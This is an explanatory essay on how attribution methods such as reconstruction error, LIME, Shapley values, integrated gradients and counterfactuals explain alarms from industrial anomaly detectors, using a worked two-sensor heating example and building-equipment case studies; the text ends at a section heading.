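# Explaining why an anomaly detector flagged a device: the limits of approximate explanations and the role of expert review

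## What does an anomaly detector's alarm tell an operator, and what does it leave out?

An anomaly detector is a model that learns what normal readings from a machine, building or plant look like and scores how far new readings depart from them. When this anomaly score crosses a set threshold, the detector raises an alarm. Companies use detectors because they have more data than their staff can watch. *From Benchmarks to Production* (Vautier, Caron and colleagues, 2026) describes one such case. The French electricity producer EDF generates more production forecasts each day than its experts can review, so software scores every forecast and passes only the strangest to the experts.

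An anomaly detector's alarm may give only a device name, a time and a score. The operator (whoever receives the alarm and must act on it) still has to work out whether anything is broken. Researchers have tried to help with explanation methods, many of which produce an attribution, a list of numbers showing how much each input contributed to the score. For a heating unit, an attribution might assign 70% of the score to a valve. How much this helps depends on what the operator wanted to know.

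### From readings to an alarm

Training a model on examples of failures is often impractical, as Sipple (2020) explains in *Interpretable, Multidimensional, Multimodal Anomaly Detection with Negative Sampling*, a Google paper on failing building equipment. Failures are rare and take many forms, new devices have no history of failing, and hardly anyone has labelled the old data. Hand-written rules also did poorly, with far too many false alarms. Buildings produce plenty of readings from ordinary days, so the detector learns from those. These readings will include a few unnoticed faults, and the method relies on there being too few to matter. The readings must also cover every normal way of running the equipment. A detector trained only on readings from working hours would probably treat a quiet Sunday as a fault.

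Someone then has to choose the threshold. *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?* (Wen and Chen, 2026) uses a common method, which is to score all the training data and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of those scores. This method needs no examples of faults, but it puts about 5% of the training data above the threshold. Sipple's devices report every five to ten minutes. At five-minute intervals, a device sends 288 readings a day, so if normal readings keep behaving as they did in training, about 14 will cross the threshold daily with nothing wrong. Working systems therefore filter further. Google's ranks the devices that stay anomalous, and EDF's sends its experts a short daily email with the highest-ranked cases. The choice of threshold depends partly on how much staff time a company will spend on checking.

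Detectors differ in how they arrive at the score. The main families are these:

- Reconstruction and prediction. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a reading and then rebuilds it. After training on normal data it rebuilds normal readings well and strange ones badly, and the gap, called the reconstruction error, serves as the score. Forecasting detectors use the gap between the value they predicted and the value that arrived.
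- Density. These detectors give a high score to a reading with few training readings near it. Local Outlier Factor, a standard example, compares the crowding around a reading with the crowding around its neighbours.
- Boundary. One-class support vector machines and a relative called support vector data description draw a surface around the normal data and score a reading by which side it falls on and how far out.
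- Isolation trees. Isolation Forest cuts the data at random, over and over, until each point stands alone. Odd points need fewer cuts.
- Classifiers trained against random points. Sipple's own method scatters made-up points across a box slightly larger than the range of the real readings, labels them all anomalous, and trains an ordinary classifier to tell the real from the made-up.

Some of the random points in Sipple's method land among the normal readings and so carry the wrong label, but Sipple argues that this is rare when there are many sensors. If normal readings fill half the range of each sensor, each added sensor halves the chance that a random point lands among them, from one in four with two sensors to one in 128 with seven.

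No family of detectors performs best on every dataset. Sipple compared them by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random anomaly as stranger than a random normal reading. On data from 15 climate-control units, his neural-network classifier reached 0.93 and Isolation Forest 0.71, but on a standard forest-cover dataset, an extended version of Isolation Forest scored 0.93 and his classifier 0.86. Newer and larger models do not always perform better. On simulated jet engines, Wen and Chen measured 0.957 for a small autoencoder fitted to the task and 0.731 for MOMENT, a general-purpose model they used without further training.

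The choice of detector family also affects the explanation. Li, Zhu and van Leeuwen (2023) point out in *A Survey on Explainable Anomaly Detection* that each detector uses its own definition of an anomaly. Local Outlier Factor flags readings in sparse surroundings, while Isolation Forest flags readings that are easy to isolate. The literal answer to "Why was this flagged?" therefore depends on the detector, and neither of these answers identifies a fault.

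### A device to think with

A variable air volume (VAV) unit is a box that controls the temperature and ventilation of one zone of an office building. *Variable Air Volume Systems* (2021), a maintenance guide from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), describes the usual arrangement. A central air handler sends cool air through ducts to many such boxes. In each box, a damper controls the airflow and a sensor measures it. Many boxes also have a hot-water coil, controlled by a valve, that can warm the air. A controller uses readings from a temperature sensor in the room to cool the room by varying the airflow, warm it through the coil, or supply just enough air for ventilation when the temperature is already right.

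The controller makes the device hard to diagnose. When one part fails, the controller pushes the other parts to compensate, and their readings become abnormal even though they are working correctly.

In *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection*, Sipple and Youssef (2022) describe a real case in which the hot water supplying a VAV unit went cool at 11:40 one morning and the anomaly score began to climb. By 11:54 the attribution assigned about 74% of the anomaly to the heating valve, which was fully open when the expected position was 50%. The valve was working correctly and had opened because the water supplied too little heat. A technician who read the attribution as a diagnosis would have replaced it unnecessarily.

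The valve position here is a symptom, a reading that is abnormal because of a fault somewhere in the system. The root cause is the fault whose repair would return the system to normal, in this case somewhere in the water supply. The root cause is often far from the symptom. Guidance from PNNL on tuning buildings describes an interior office whose heating valve was about 40% open during working hours in June. The likely explanation is either that the minimum airflow setting in the control software is too high or that the air handler, a separate machine, sends out air that is too cold.

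### Four questions behind one alarm

An operator who sees an alarm may want to know which readings raised the score, which component is faulty, why it failed, or what to do about it. An attribution addresses only the first question, because it has one entry per reading and none for a fault, a cause or a repair.

Abnormal readings are hard to trace to a faulty component because the two do not match one to one. *Development of FDD-ON* (Chen, Fricke and colleagues, 2026) catalogues faults in heating, ventilation and air-conditioning equipment. For variable air volume (VAV) units, it lists 53 types of fault but only 14 kinds of measurement in which they can show up. Abnormal airflow alone can come from 26 classes of fault. Different faults can also affect the same group of measurements. In an air handler, a pressure sensor that reads too low and an outdoor damper stuck too far open can produce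 similar abnormalities in fan speed, fan power and cooling valve position, so an operator with a perfect list of abnormal readings would still have to choose between the two faults.

Sipple's rule of thumb for technicians is that an anomaly attributed to a single reading usually means a broken sensor, while attribution to several readings helps to locate a mechanical failure such as a stuck damper. The rule is sensible, but one of the datasets in his later paper with Youssef contains a counterexample. A VAV unit's temperature sensor failed intermittently, and the airflow rose well above its setpoint, the hot-water valve stayed open and the recorded room temperature fell below target. One bad sensor disturbed several readings, presumably because the controller acted on the false temperature. In *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies*, Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken (2026)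 criticise most existing methods for focusing on which variables are responsible and ignoring whether a value was recorded wrongly or the underlying process changed. A low temperature reading might mean a cold office or a faulty sensor in a warm one.

Knowing which component is faulty still does not tell the operator what repair it needs. Chen and colleagues give the example of a damper stuck in an air handler. If a wire to its controller has come loose, reconnecting it costs almost nothing. If the motor that moves the damper has failed, the building may need a new part and several hours of labour. They add that maintenance records seldom say why a fault occurred, so a model has little data from which to learn the cause. The operator ultimately needs an instruction. *Physics-Informed Large Language Models for HVAC Anomaly Detection with Autonomous Rule Generation* (2025) contrasts a numbered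 fault code, which the reader must look up in a manual, with an instruction to inspect the damper linkage.

Machine-learning papers often use "root cause" to mean the input where a disturbance started. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026), which deals with blast-furnace data from the engineering company Paul Wurth, identifies "feature26", a column of sensor data, as the root cause of one anomaly. That column may be an excellent place to start looking, but a technician would still have to find the fault behind it.

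### Explainability and interpretability

Sipple and Youssef divide this work into explainability and interpretability. Explainability is an algorithmic task in which the software takes an observation and reports its symptoms as an attribution. Interpretability is a cognitive task in which the expert combines the attribution with knowledge of the equipment to form a hypothesis about the fault. Borrowing from communication theory, they compare the detector to a transmitter and the expert to a receiver.

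Sipple and Youssef also define the distinction formally. An explanation function turns an observation of *D* readings into an attribution, which is *D* numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to at most 1. An interpretation function turns those numbers into a subset of *C*, the set of all diagnostic conditions that the expert knows. Because the result is a subset, it may hold several candidate faults or none. And because *C* contains only what the expert knows, the result cannot include a fault outside the expert's experience, however good the attribution. The formula understates what the expert has to work with, since its only input is the attribution. In their prose, Sipple and Youssef have the expert weigh the observation and the context of the system too, which is surely closer to what a technician does.

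Other researchers use the words differently. Li and colleagues mention the distinction and then treat the terms as synonyms, as they say most of the field does. *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (Cummins, Sommers and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes them in another way. It uses "explainable" for methods applied after training to a model too complex to read, and "interpretable" for a model simple enough to understand without them. By that definition a small decision tree is interpretable even if nobody looks at it, whereas for Sipple and Youssef interpretation begins only when an expert does. "Attribution" and "diagnosis" are less ambiguous names for the two steps.

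### Approximate, faithful, correct

An approximate explanation simplifies what the model computed, so it matches the model only in part. A detector for a VAV unit may combine a dozen readings in a complicated, curved function, and an attribution replaces that function with one number per reading. Sipple and Youssef note that in non-linear models these numbers are local approximations. They describe a flat surface fitted to the curved one, which fits well only near the point where the two touch. Another approach is to build a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complex one. Cummins and colleagues give the example of a decision tree or linear formula that stands in for a neural network. An explanation drawn from the surrogate describes the surrogate rather than the original model.

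The format of an attribution causes some of the loss. Sipple describes a thermostat whose measured and target temperatures are each within their normal range but have stopped moving together. An attribution must still divide responsibility for the alarm between the two temperatures, and it cannot show that the problem is their mismatch.

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what the model computed, and correct if it is right about the equipment. The 74% blame on the heating valve could be a faithful account of the score but would still be the wrong diagnosis. Sipple reports that most of the anomalies that needed no repair came from exceptional spaces such as laboratories and unoccupied zones. In such a room, an attribution may accurately point to an unusual temperature even though nothing is broken. An explanation can also be correct without being faithful. Suppose a detector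 reacts to the hour of the day, the explanation method wrongly blames the airflow, and the damper happens to be stuck. The technician repairs the right part, and nobody learns that the hour triggered the alarm.

Li and colleagues give three definitions of an anomaly that help separate an explanation's faithfulness from its correctness: what the user wants to catch, what the detector actually catches, and what the explanation method treats as the reason. In their example, a bank wants to catch fraud, its detector catches unusually large payments or payments from new places, and the explanation for one flagged payment is that it happened at midnight. An explanation is faithful if it agrees with the detector and correct if it agrees with what the user cares about. Oddly, the survey then combines all three definitions into a single desirable property, "fidelity", defined as consistency among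 them. When the detector is wrong, no explanation can agree with both the detector and the truth, so a method that scores well on faithfulness must score badly on correctness, and vice versa.

The confusion between correctness and faithfulness persists in recent work. *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* (2026), a paper on detecting anomalies in images, calls its explanations largely faithful because they name the true type of anomaly in 73.8% of cases on average. That figure measures correctness, so it can't show whether the remaining explanations are unfaithful or faithfully describe a detector that got the type wrong. The paper's better argument for faithfulness is that its explanations reuse the scores the detector relies on.

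Researchers can test an explanation's faithfulness using only the model, by changing its inputs and watching the score. Testing correctness requires a record of what was wrong with the equipment, and such records are scarce. *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026), a review of the field, still calls for datasets that link each anomaly to its root cause instead of only marking it as an anomaly.

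## How do explanation methods divide the blame among sensors?

Explanation methods assign blame by comparing a reading with an alternative, and they differ mainly in which alternative they use. A valve position, for example, can only raise an anomaly score relative to some other position. Some methods compare the reading with the detector's own reconstruction of it, some with slightly altered copies of it, and others with a baseline, a normal reading that represents what the reading should have been. Two methods can therefore explain the same alarm differently without either being wrong, even for a device with only two sensors.

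### A device with two sensors

A heating unit might report the position of its hot-water valve, *v*, and the temperature of the air it supplies, *t*. Both readings are in standard units, so 0 is each sensor's average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Opening the valve warms the air, so the two readings normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8.

The detector scores each reading by its squared Mahalanobis distance, a classic statistical measure of how far a reading lies from the average. Departures that break the usual correlation count for more. For these two sensors, the score is

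f(v, t) = (v² − 1.6vt + t²) / 0.36

where 1.6 is twice the correlation and 0.36 is one minus its square. The alarm threshold is 9.21, which 1% of normal readings exceed if they follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser (2022), in *Multivariate outlier explanations using Shapley values and Mahalanobis distances*, use the same correlation and the same 99% boundary to illustrate their own method.

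The unit now reports v = 2 and t = 0. The score is 4/0.36, or 11.1, which sets off the alarm. The valve is open unusually far, but not extremely so, and the temperature is exactly average. The combination is very unusual because the temperature is normally around 1.6 when the valve is at 2.

### Ranking by reconstruction error

Detectors that rebuild their input, such as autoencoders, supply an explanation almost for free. If x̂ᵢ is the rebuilt value for sensor *i*, that sensor's error is

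eᵢ = (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

The anomaly score is the sum or average of these errors, and the explanation is the list of errors with the largest first.

Principal component analysis with one component is enough to model the two sensors. It reduces each reading to a single number and rebuilds both values from it. Since the valve and the temperature normally move together, the model in effect replaces both values with their average. It rebuilds the reading (2, 0) as (1, 1), so each sensor is off by 1 and gets 50% of the blame.

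This model is a different detector from the Mahalanobis distance but is closely related to it. Its error measures only the mismatch between the two sensors, which accounts for 10 of the 11.1 points in the Mahalanobis score.

A strange value at one sensor can produce a large error at another. The model rebuilt the temperature as 1 partly because the valve was at 2. Some researchers therefore treat the total error as the score and trace it back to the inputs with a separate method. *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection* (2026) studies an autoencoder trained on sound recordings. It maps the error at each point of a recording's spectrogram and also applies integrated gradients to the total error. *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization* (2025) lists earlier studies that applied Shapley values to the errors of principal component analysis and of autoencoders.

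The two approaches can give very different results. In the example, the total error is (v − t)²/2 = 2. The ranking splits it evenly, while Shapley values and integrated gradients both assign all of it to the valve if they start from the average reading (0, 0).

Machines produce streams of readings, so a method that ranks sensors also needs a rule for handling time. In *Counterfactual Explanation for Auto-Encoder Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, Srinivasan, Ravi and colleagues (2024), working at the truck maker Scania, use windows of 64 time steps. They select a sensor only if its error exceeds three quarters of the window's 90th-percentile error for more than 90% of the window. This rule selects sensors with persistent errors and would skip one with a single brief spike.

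### Local linear surrogates

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). "Model-agnostic" means that the method works for any detector, because it needs only the detector's outputs. *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (2026) describes the steps. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the input, runs the detector on each, and fits a simple model, usually a linear formula, to the results. Copies closer to the original count for more in the fit. The formula's coefficients are the attribution.

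Formally, as *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) writes it, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here L measures the mismatch between *g* and the detector *f*, πₓ gives more weight to points near the reading *x*, and Ω penalises complexity so that the formula stays short enough to read.

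Near the reading (2, 0), the best linear fit to the Mahalanobis score is

f ≈ 11.1 + 11.1(v − 2) − 8.9t

Opening the valve further would raise the score by 11.1 points per standard deviation, and warmer air would lower it by 8.9. The temperature has a large coefficient even though its value is exactly average. Someone who looked only for positive coefficients would notice the valve but miss the temperature's −8.9, which is arguably more useful because it shows that the air is too cold for a valve in that position.

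These coefficients are rates, so they do not add up to the score. A common fix is to multiply each rate by the sensor's distance from its average, but this gives 22.2 for the valve and 0 for the temperature, which together are twice the score. The formula is also inaccurate far from the flagged reading. At a temperature of 1.6, it predicts a score of −3.1, which is impossible for a squared distance, while the true score is 4.

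Flat regions cause a different problem. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays level. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, even though the input is solely responsible for the output. Sundararajan and colleagues add that LIME's neighbourhood is not guaranteed to reach beyond the level part. Many anomaly detectors are prone to this problem because they give nearly the same score to everything far from normal. Sipple and Youssef suspect that small, noisy slopes around the anomaly explain why LIME did worst of the three methods they compared.

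### Shapley values

Shapley values avoid the flat region by measuring the full change in score from a baseline. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the joint earnings of a group of players. In anomaly detection, the players are sensors and the earnings are the score. The calculation starts with every sensor at its baseline value, switches the sensors one at a time to their anomalous values, and records how much the score changes at each switch. Since the order can affect these changes, a sensor's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders.

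Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the formula in its usual form, which groups the orders by which sensors came earlier:

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (d − |C| − 1)! / d! ] × [ W(C with i) − W(C) ]

The sum runs over every group *C* of sensors that leaves out sensor *i*. |C| is the size of the group, and *d* is the total number of sensors. W(C) is the score when only the sensors in *C* have their anomalous values. The factorials give the fraction of all sensor orderings in which exactly the members of *C* come before *i*.

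Shapley proved that no other formula meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never changes the result gets nothing, and when two games are added together, each player's share is the sum of their shares in the separate games. Lundberg and Lee built the explanation method SHAP on this result in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They showed that similar uniqueness results cover a class of methods that explain an output as a sum of contributions.

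With the average reading (0, 0) as the baseline, the example needs only four scores:

- neither sensor switched: 0
- valve only: 11.1
- temperature only: 0
- both: 11.1

In either order, the valve adds 11.1 and the temperature adds nothing, so the valve gets all the blame. The temperature adds nothing because the chosen baseline has the same temperature as the reading, so switching from one to the other cannot change anything.

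Shapley values can also be negative. If the reading were (2, 1), the score would be 5, divided into 6.7 for the valve and −1.7 for the temperature. The temperature's value is negative because the warmer air partly explains the open valve, which lowers the score.

The formula doesn't specify what value a sensor has before it is switched. Sarpong and Commey describe three common choices: a fixed reference value, an average over many reference readings, and an average over only those readings that agree with the sensors already switched. The last option accounts for correlations between sensors. A simple version sets each unswitched sensor to its expected value given the switched ones. Once the valve is at 2, the expected temperature is 1.6, so W(valve only) falls from 11.1 to 4. For the same detector and reading, the Shapley values become 7.6 for the valve and 3.6 for the temperature, or 68%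 and 32%.

Mayrhofer and Filzmoser prefer the fixed average, largely because of cost. For the squared Mahalanobis distance it reduces the whole sum to

φᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) × Σⱼ (xⱼ − μⱼ) ωᵢⱼ

where μ holds the averages and ω is the inverse of the covariance matrix. They claim a second advantage, that W(C) equals the score the sensors in *C* would get if they were the only sensors. That is false for correlated sensors. A valve at 2, judged without the temperature, has a squared distance of 4, while their definition gives 11.1. The property they want belongs to the version that fills in expected values. *Explainable Outlier Detection for Multivariate Functional Data* (2026) has since extended their decomposition to measurements that vary over time, so that it divides the score by moment as well as by variable.

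Most detectors have no such shortcut, and the number of groups doubles with every added sensor. The VAV units that Sipple and Youssef studied report 12 readings, which makes 4,096 groups. A water-treatment testbed with 51 sensors has more than two quadrillion. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for an exact calculation at about 20 inputs. Beyond that, software estimates the values, often with a version of SHAP called KernelSHAP. It scores a sample of the groups and fits a linear formula to the results, much as LIME does, but it gives a group of *k* sensors the weight

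(d − 1) / [ N(k) × k × (d − k) ]

where N(k) is the number of groups of that size. Very small and very large groups get the most weight. If KernelSHAP could score every group, this weighting would make its coefficients exactly equal to the Shapley values.

Methods built for one type of detector can be much faster because they reuse its internal structure. ExIFFI explains extended isolation forests, whose trees divide the data with sloping cuts. It follows a reading down each tree and measures how unevenly each cut divided the data. It then credits the sensors according to the direction of the cut, adds up the credits, and corrects for sensors that appear in more cuts. Frizzo, Borsatti and colleagues (2024) tested ExIFFI on industrial data in *Interpretable Data-driven Anomaly Detection in Industrial Processes with ExIFFI*. On simulated data from a chemical plant with 52 variables, it explained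 one anomaly in 0.009 seconds, while KernelSHAP took 112 seconds. In the two-sensor example, the cut that best separates (2, 0) from normal readings weights the valve and the temperature 56 to 44, so ExIFFI would probably divide the blame fairly evenly. An older method, DIFFI, does a similar job for ordinary isolation forests.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients for neural networks. It also goes from a baseline to the reading, but it moves all the sensors together along a straight line and adds up each sensor's effect on the way. For a reading *x* and a baseline *b*, the contribution of sensor *i* is

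Bᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

The integral is the average slope of the score with respect to sensor *i* along the line, with α running from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the reading. Multiplying this slope by the difference between the sensor's reading and its baseline gives the amount of the score change attributed to that sensor. Software approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually come within 5% of the exact value.

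The contributions always add up to the difference between the two scores:

Σ Bᵢ = f(x) − f(b)

The sensors' shares add up to the difference between the device's score and the baseline's, a property called completeness. It holds because the total change in score along a path is the sum of all the small changes, and each small change is the sum of the sensors' effects. Programmers can use completeness as a check, because if the shares don't add up to the difference, the sum needs more points along the path. Passing the check does not show that the division is right, since any division with the correct total would pass. The method also explains only the difference from the baseline, so if the baseline has a score of 4, those 4 points remain unexplained.

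The line from the baseline (0, 0) to the reading (2, 0) runs along the valve axis, so the temperature doesn't change and its contribution is zero. The slope for the valve rises steadily from 0 to 11.1, with an average of 5.6. Multiplying that average by the distance of 2 gives 11.1, so the valve again gets all the blame.

For a squared Mahalanobis distance with a fixed baseline, Shapley values and integrated gradients reduce to the same expression, so an operator should not take their agreement as confirmation. The two methods can differ for other functions. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example where the output is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input values are (1, 3). Integrated gradients attributes the whole output to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline, while the Shapley calculation attributes half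 to each. They admit that preferring one answer "seems somewhat subjective".

They had also argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its kind with certain desirable properties. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that other researchers found counterexamples to these uniqueness claims, then prove uniqueness under four other sets of conditions. Such proofs can justify the formula, but the user still has to supply the baseline.

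### Choosing a baseline

For a network that recognises objects in photographs, a common baseline is a black image, which shows nothing. Sensors have no such blank. A temperature of zero degrees is a measurement like any other, and probably an alarming one in an office. Sipple solved this by using real normal readings as baselines. His classifier F gives a score near 1 to normal readings and near 0 to anomalies, and his procedure has three steps:

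1. Run the classifier on the training data and keep the readings it scores as almost certainly normal. In his demonstration, that meant a score of at least 0.99.
2. Put all sensors on a common scale and find the kept reading *u* that is nearest to the anomaly *x* in straight-line distance.
3. Integrate the gradient of F along the line from the anomaly to that reading.

The blame for sensor *i* is then

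Bᵢ = (uᵢ − xᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x + α(u − x)) dα

Because F is close to 0 at one end of the line and close to 1 at the other, completeness makes the blame add up to about 1. Sipple can therefore report it as percentages, such as the 74% for the heating valve in the VAV case. Technicians are also shown the values of the nearest normal reading as the expected values, such as the valve position of 50% in that case. Sipple and Youssef support this comparison with a normal reading by citing psychology research, which found that people prefer explanations of why one thing happened instead of another.

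The baseline can decide the answer. Three candidates for the two-sensor example all score well below the alarm threshold:

- From (0, 0), the average reading, integrated gradients assigns 11.1 points to the valve and 0 to the temperature.
- From (1, 1), where both sensors are moderately high, it assigns 6.1 to the valve and 3.9 to the temperature.
- From (2, 1.6), where the valve is just as open and the air is as warm as it should be, it assigns 0 to the valve and 7.1 to the temperature.

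Sipple's rule would select (1, 1), the nearest of these three to the anomaly. This has the advantage of requiring the smallest overall change, but that change may not be the one that undoes the fault.

Mayrhofer and Filzmoser found a similar reversal with five variables, each with an average of 0 and all correlated at 0.9. Their anomalous reading was (0, 1, 2, 2.2, 2.5). Their procedure flagged the last three variables, which are furthest from 0, when the reference point was the average. It flagged the first two, which had not risen with the rest, when the reference point was based on predicting each variable from the others.

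Choosing a baseline is harder for devices with several normal modes. Suppose an office unit keeps a room at 21°C by day and lets it drift to 16°C at night. The average of about 18°C belongs to neither mode and might look anomalous. Using real readings as baselines avoids this problem, but only if the set includes some from each mode. If they all came from the daytime, the software would compare a damper fault at 3 a.m. with normal afternoon operation and could assign much of the blame to the setpoint and the hour, even though both were normal for the night.

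Random sampling does not guarantee such coverage when a device spends most of its time in one mode. Sipple and Youssef instead sort the confidently normal readings into clusters and draw a limited number from each. On data from 36 VAV units, this produced a baseline set less than half the size of a simple random one and covered the normal readings much better. They prove that two baselines give almost the same attribution if they are very close together, equally far from the anomaly and equally normal, so a few points per cluster are enough. Baselines from different modes can give different attributions. In their example, an anomaly lies equally far from two modes, and the mode the baseline comes from determines which of two sensors gets all the blame. Sipple and Youssef accept both attributions as valid.

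A newer approach chooses different normal readings for each sensor. To judge sensor *i*, *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* looks for normal periods in which all the other sensors behaved much as they do now, and borrows the values of sensor *i* from them. The attribution is the average drop in the score:

φᵢ = average of [ f(x) − f(x with sensor i replaced) ]

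In the example, normal readings with the valve near 2 have temperatures around 1.6, so replacing the temperature with a typical value lowers the score by about 7.1. Normal readings with the temperature near 0 have the valve near 0, so replacing the valve reading lowers the score by about 11.1. Both sensors now look suspicious. The two reductions add up to more than the score because correcting either sensor removes the same mismatch between them. On data from the water-treatment testbed, the method ranked the right sensors near the top far more often than KernelSHAP did.

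### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual is an altered version of the reading that would not have raised the alarm. It gives the operator new sensor values instead of shares of blame. The usual way to find one is to start from the anomalous reading *x* and adjust a copy *x′* in small steps to minimise

cost(x′) + λ × distance(x, x′)

The cost term is high while the detector still scores the copy as anomalous. The distance term penalizes large changes, and λ sets how strongly.

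The two-sensor example has many counterfactuals. If both sensors may change, the nearest reading at the threshold is about (1.89, 0.09). If only one may change, moving the valve from 2 to 1.82 or the temperature to 0.23 is enough. These changes all stop at the alarm threshold, so they show how to silence the alarm more than how the device should behave. For a larger margin, the valve could move to 0, which lowers the score to 0, or the temperature could move to 1.6, which lowers it to 4. There is no mathematical reason to think that any of these repairs is the real one.

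With more sensors, a counterfactual often changes nearly every signal slightly, which Srinivasan and colleagues argue hides the signals that matter. Their software changed only the sensors that their test had flagged for persistent error and held the rest fixed. On data from a truck with 11 signals, this restricted version changed about 17% of the signals, while the ordinary version changed 99%. The detector classified 99% of the restricted version's results as normal. On a laboratory pump rig, it classified only 67% as normal, so in about a third of cases changing the selected signals was not enough to produce a normal reading.

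An autoencoder's reconstruction can also serve as a counterfactual, since it is the model's normal version of the reading. In the example, the reconstruction is (1, 1), with a Mahalanobis score of 1.1. In both of Srinivasan and colleagues' datasets, the detector classified every reconstruction as normal, but the reconstructions changed all the signals.

### What was wrong with the device

In the example, the valve was working. The room needed heat, the controller correctly commanded the valve to open, and the air warmed. But the temperature sensor was stuck at its average value and kept reporting 0.

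Setting the temperature alone to 1.6, roughly what a working sensor would have shown, lowers the score from 11.1 to 4 and ends the alarm. Yet Shapley values and integrated gradients, starting from the average reading, gave that sensor no blame at all. Neither calculation contains an error. Each method correctly answered a different question:

| Method | Valve | Temperature | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
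| Reconstruction error | 50% | 50% | How far is each sensor from its rebuilt value? |
| Local slopes (LIME) | 11.1 | −8.9 | How would a small change in each sensor affect the score? |
| Shapley values or integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 11.1 | 0 | What raised the score above that of an average reading? |
| Shapley values with expected values filled in | 7.6 | 3.6 | What does each sensor add to what the others predict? |
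| Integrated gradients from (1, 1) | 6.1 | 3.9 | What separates this reading from a nearby normal one? |
| Counterfactual, temperature only | stays at 2 | becomes 1.6 | What temperature would fit this valve position best? |

The last row matches the fault only because someone chose to hold the valve fixed. If the valve's position sensor had failed instead, it could have shown 2 while the valve was at its average. The air temperature would have been average too, so the unit would have reported the same (2, 0) and every number in the table would have been the same. A technician couldn't distinguish the two faults using only this reading and this detector, but could do so by checking the controller's record of its commands or measuring the air temperature with a thermometer.

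Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they ask researchers to report those assumptions along with the results. For an operator, the most useful assumption to know is probably the baseline. An operator who sees "valve 100%" may simply blame the valve, but adding "compared with an average reading" at least prompts them to ask whether the valve should have been at its average.

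Srinivasan and colleagues found a real case of this fault in their truck data. Two signals that normally moved together, with a correlation of 0.99, had stopped doing so because one had gone flat. Their method selected the flat signal and produced a counterfactual in which it moved with the other again. Their window of 64 time steps could show that a signal had stopped changing, whereas the operator in the example has only one reading. Even so, they concluded that the sensor was broken only after combining the explanation with knowledge of the truck.

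## What do approximate explanations leave out by design?

A better baseline can improve an attribution, but some information will be missing with any baseline because the formula doesn't include it. For example, some detectors forecast a reading and raise an alarm when the forecast is far off. The standard explanation methods can describe the forecast in detail and still leave out the error that set off the alarm.

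### Explaining the forecast instead of the error

A detector for a building's electricity meter might use a regression model, f(x), to predict consumption from inputs *x* such as the outdoor temperature and the hour. It would raise an alarm when f(x) differs from the metered consumption, *y*, by an unusually large amount. In *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution*, Idé and Abe (2023) proved that the attributions LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients give to the inputs do not depend on *y*, and they call such methods "deviation-agnostic".

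Suppose the baseline is a mild morning at 20°C, with a forecast of 50 kW, and the forecast for this afternoon, at 30°C, is 100 kW. Integrated gradients attributes 40 of the extra 50 kW to the temperature and 10 to the hour. This attribution is the same whether the meter reads 100 kW, as expected, or 140 kW, so it doesn't explain to the operator why consumption is 40% too high in the second case.

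Explaining the difference instead of the forecast does not help. Write the difference as F(x, y) = f(x) − y. Its slope with respect to any input is

∂F/∂xᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

because *y* does not change when xᵢ does. Integrated gradients uses only these slopes and the input's distance from its baseline, and *y* appears in neither, so the answer is still 40 and 10. If the software gives the meter its own entry in the attribution, that entry absorbs all of the unexplained consumption. It then tells the operator that the meter reading is high, which the alarm had already done.

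In a Shapley value, *y* also cancels, because it lowers the output by the same amount before and after each switch. In LIME, subtracting the same *y* from every output moves the fitted line up or down without changing its coefficients.

These proofs have a narrower scope than the paper's conclusion that the three methods "cannot be a viable solution for anomaly attribution". They require *y* to enter by simple subtraction, and many anomaly scores don't work that way. The slope of the squared error (f(x) − y)², for example, is

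2(f(x) − y) × ∂f/∂xᵢ

which does depend on the meter. The theorems also don't cover an autoencoder's total error, the Mahalanobis distance or Sipple's classifier. Idé and Abe cite Sipple for the version of integrated gradients in their experiments, but they apply it to f(x) − y, whereas he applied it to the classifier's score.

Squaring the error changes the size of the local slopes but not their proportions, because the factor 2(f(x) − y) is the same for every input. Integrated gradients has the same weakness when the forecaster is linear. In the example, it would still attribute the error to temperature and hour in a ratio of 4 to 1, whatever the meter reading.

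Some recent work explains the forecast and uses the meter reading only to label the result. In *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data*, Noorchenarboo and Grolinger (2025) compute SHAP values for a consumption forecast and then check whether the actual reading was higher or lower. If it was higher, they label the inputs that lowered the forecast "contributors" to the anomaly and those that raised it "offsets". In one home, the forecast was 1.60 and the actual reading was 4.75, but a reading of 10 would have produced the same SHAP values and labels.

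### Likelihood compensation

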